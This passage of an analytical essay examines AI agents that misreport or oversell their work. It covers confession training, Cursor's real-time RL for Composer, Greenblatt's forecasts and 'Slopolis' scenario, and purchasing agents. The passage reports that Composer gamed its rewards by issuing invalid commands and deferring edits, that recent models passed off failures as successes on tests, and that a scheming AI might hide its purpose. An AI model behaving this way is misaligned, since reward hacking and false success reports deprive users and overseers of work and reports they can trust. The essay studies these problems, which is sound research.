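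The method works less well when the model is confused. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to leave out a failure caused by a misunderstanding than one caused by deliberate cheating. An agent that mistakes a flawed proof for the textbook version can't report the flaw, because it doesn't know the flaw is there.

A reply on LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, raises a more basic problem. A true confession is easy to check, but a statement that everything is fine is as hard to check as the original work. The critic agrees that the training can help while AIs are bad at predicting which lies will go undetected, but doubts that this will last. The experiment with the weak grader can't settle this, because anyone who looks closely can easily count words.

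### Training on what happens later

Developers can also wait to see how the work turns out, which should help with agents that stop too soon. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short tasks gave up early even when they had more time.

A developer can simulate the outcome, as Vending-Bench does with a year of business, or observe it with real customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards, trains on them, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with real users, the new model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

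Composer also found ways to avoid being scored. Cursor originally discarded attempts with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both behaviours and corrected the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that the company can learn what to fix from every attempted hack.

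They may be right about faults that users notice, but users can also keep an edit because nobody has discovered what is wrong with it. When Opus 4.5 failed to convert Greenblatt's program, his existing tests still all passed, and a less careful user might have kept the code for months. Measuring what users keep is therefore still a way of measuring apparent success, though over a longer period.

Purchasing agents would be harder to train this way because the outcomes of their decisions take so long to appear. At Cursor's pace, a company could release more than 400 versions of a model in the three months it takes to judge a supplier. It would then be training the latest version on decisions made by a much older one, which Jackson and colleagues say makes training more difficult and more prone to over-optimisation. Simulations avoid the wait, but Jackson and colleagues find it easier to simulate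 a computer than the person using it. A simulation for purchasing agents would need realistic suppliers, including dishonest ones.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt worries that training on real use could fix sloppiness but also teach a model to pursue apparent success over months, which is how his takeover scenario starts.

Inoculation prompting is also harder to apply to real use. This technique tries to keep cheating from spreading by telling the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. Developers can't put that sentence in a real customer's request. They could add it afterwards, but then they would be training the model on responses it gave to a different prompt. Greenblatt expects this to work less well, partly because a capable model may be able to tell that the actions weren't its own.

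### Greenblatt's forecasts so far

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AIs. He put the chance that it would be virtually gone at about 45%.

These forecasts are about work that is as hard for the AIs of 2027 as his projects were for the AIs of 2026. The work must also be about as hard to check as those projects were, and about as far from what developers train for. He was more confident that AIs would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

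He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts disagree and checking may be little easier than doing the work. With less confidence, he expected it to persist on work that a human expert with AI help couldn't check fairly quickly.

Eight months later, the evidence is mixed, though the autumn's models look better than the summer's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the summer's models, than in any other public model it had tested. The model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Of the autumn's models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol passed off failures as successes on Terminal-Bench about half as often as their predecessors, though Claude Fable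 5.1 did much worse.

A large reduction in the habit by April 2027 therefore seems quite possible, at least on ordinary agent work. Greenblatt's 45% estimate for its virtual disappearance seems too high, because recent models still misreport at least a quarter of their failures on a well-known, automatically graded test.

Even the good results may make the models look better than they are. A fixed test becomes easier as models improve, whereas Greenblatt's forecasts are about tasks near the limit of models' abilities. He also points out that companies work directly to improve the measures they publish. Nobody has repeated his kind of project with the newest models under comparable conditions, so his main forecasts are still unresolved. The autumn tests provide very little evidence about conceptual work, where he expected the least progress.

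### Four ways to fix it, applied to purchasing

Greenblatt lists four ways companies might fix the problem well enough to automate AI research. He considers how each would affect safety research, and the same list can be applied to buying and building things.

| How companies fix the problem | What it could mean for purchasing | Greenblatt's view of the effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Collect good data on useful tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Train on orders, deliveries, returns and equipment failures | May not improve much where work is hard to check |
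| Concentrate on easy measurements and become extremely good at them | Rely on acceptance tests, sensors and payment by results | No help with the work that is harder to check |
| Develop better ways to oversee tasks on which people largely agree | Have experts with AI assistants grade supplier checks and installation work | Helps with some of it, but not nearly enough |
| Find training whose effects carry over to all kinds of work | Agents become diligent in purchasing along with everything else | Probably solves most or all of it, unless the AIs are scheming |

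Any of the four could remove much of the limit in purchasing, but only general training would do so in conceptual research. People mostly agree on what a proper electrical inspection involves, and skipping one can eventually lead to a fault. They agree much less on what would make a theory of alignment correct.

AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to fix the habit in purchasing tasks. A customer who pays for an agent to check suppliers and receives faulty parts will complain, demand a refund or go elsewhere. The customer will also have records of what arrived and what broke.

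A company that sells such agents can learn from all its customers, so it gets far more results than a single buyer does. If its agents choose 10,000 suppliers a month and 1% of those choices turn out badly, it will receive 10,000 results a month after the initial wait, including 100 failures. Customers might refuse to share their records, and it may be hard to trace a failure to the step that caused it, but the company can often overcome these obstacles by spending money.

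Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives will reasonably quickly fix the faults that are easy to notice, but he doubts that they alone will fix the rest. He calls one possible result "Slopolis", a world in which even highly capable AIs produce work that looks good but is poor wherever it is hard to check. Agents there might run warehouses and construction sites well but produce unreliable safety research. METR found that newer models are better at designing tests, which is a reason to hope that the gap between easy-to-check and hard-to-check work won't become so wide.

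Greenblatt suggests that people who care about safety should concentrate on the very hard-to-check cases, since companies will probably fix much of the rest anyway. He also thinks it promising to persuade companies to spend less on raw capability and more on reducing sloppiness. The second suggestion has a drawback for anyone who relies on the limit argument, because less sloppy agents would also be better at running a dangerous scheme.

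Commercial training would still not teach an AI everything a secret scheme requires. A legitimate buyer can give its real name, call in an independent inspector and take a cheating supplier to court. An AI that had to hide its purpose would lose some of those protections, and if it had always had them in training, it might not know how to manage without them. It would keep them if it could buy openly, as part of a business that people had asked it to run.
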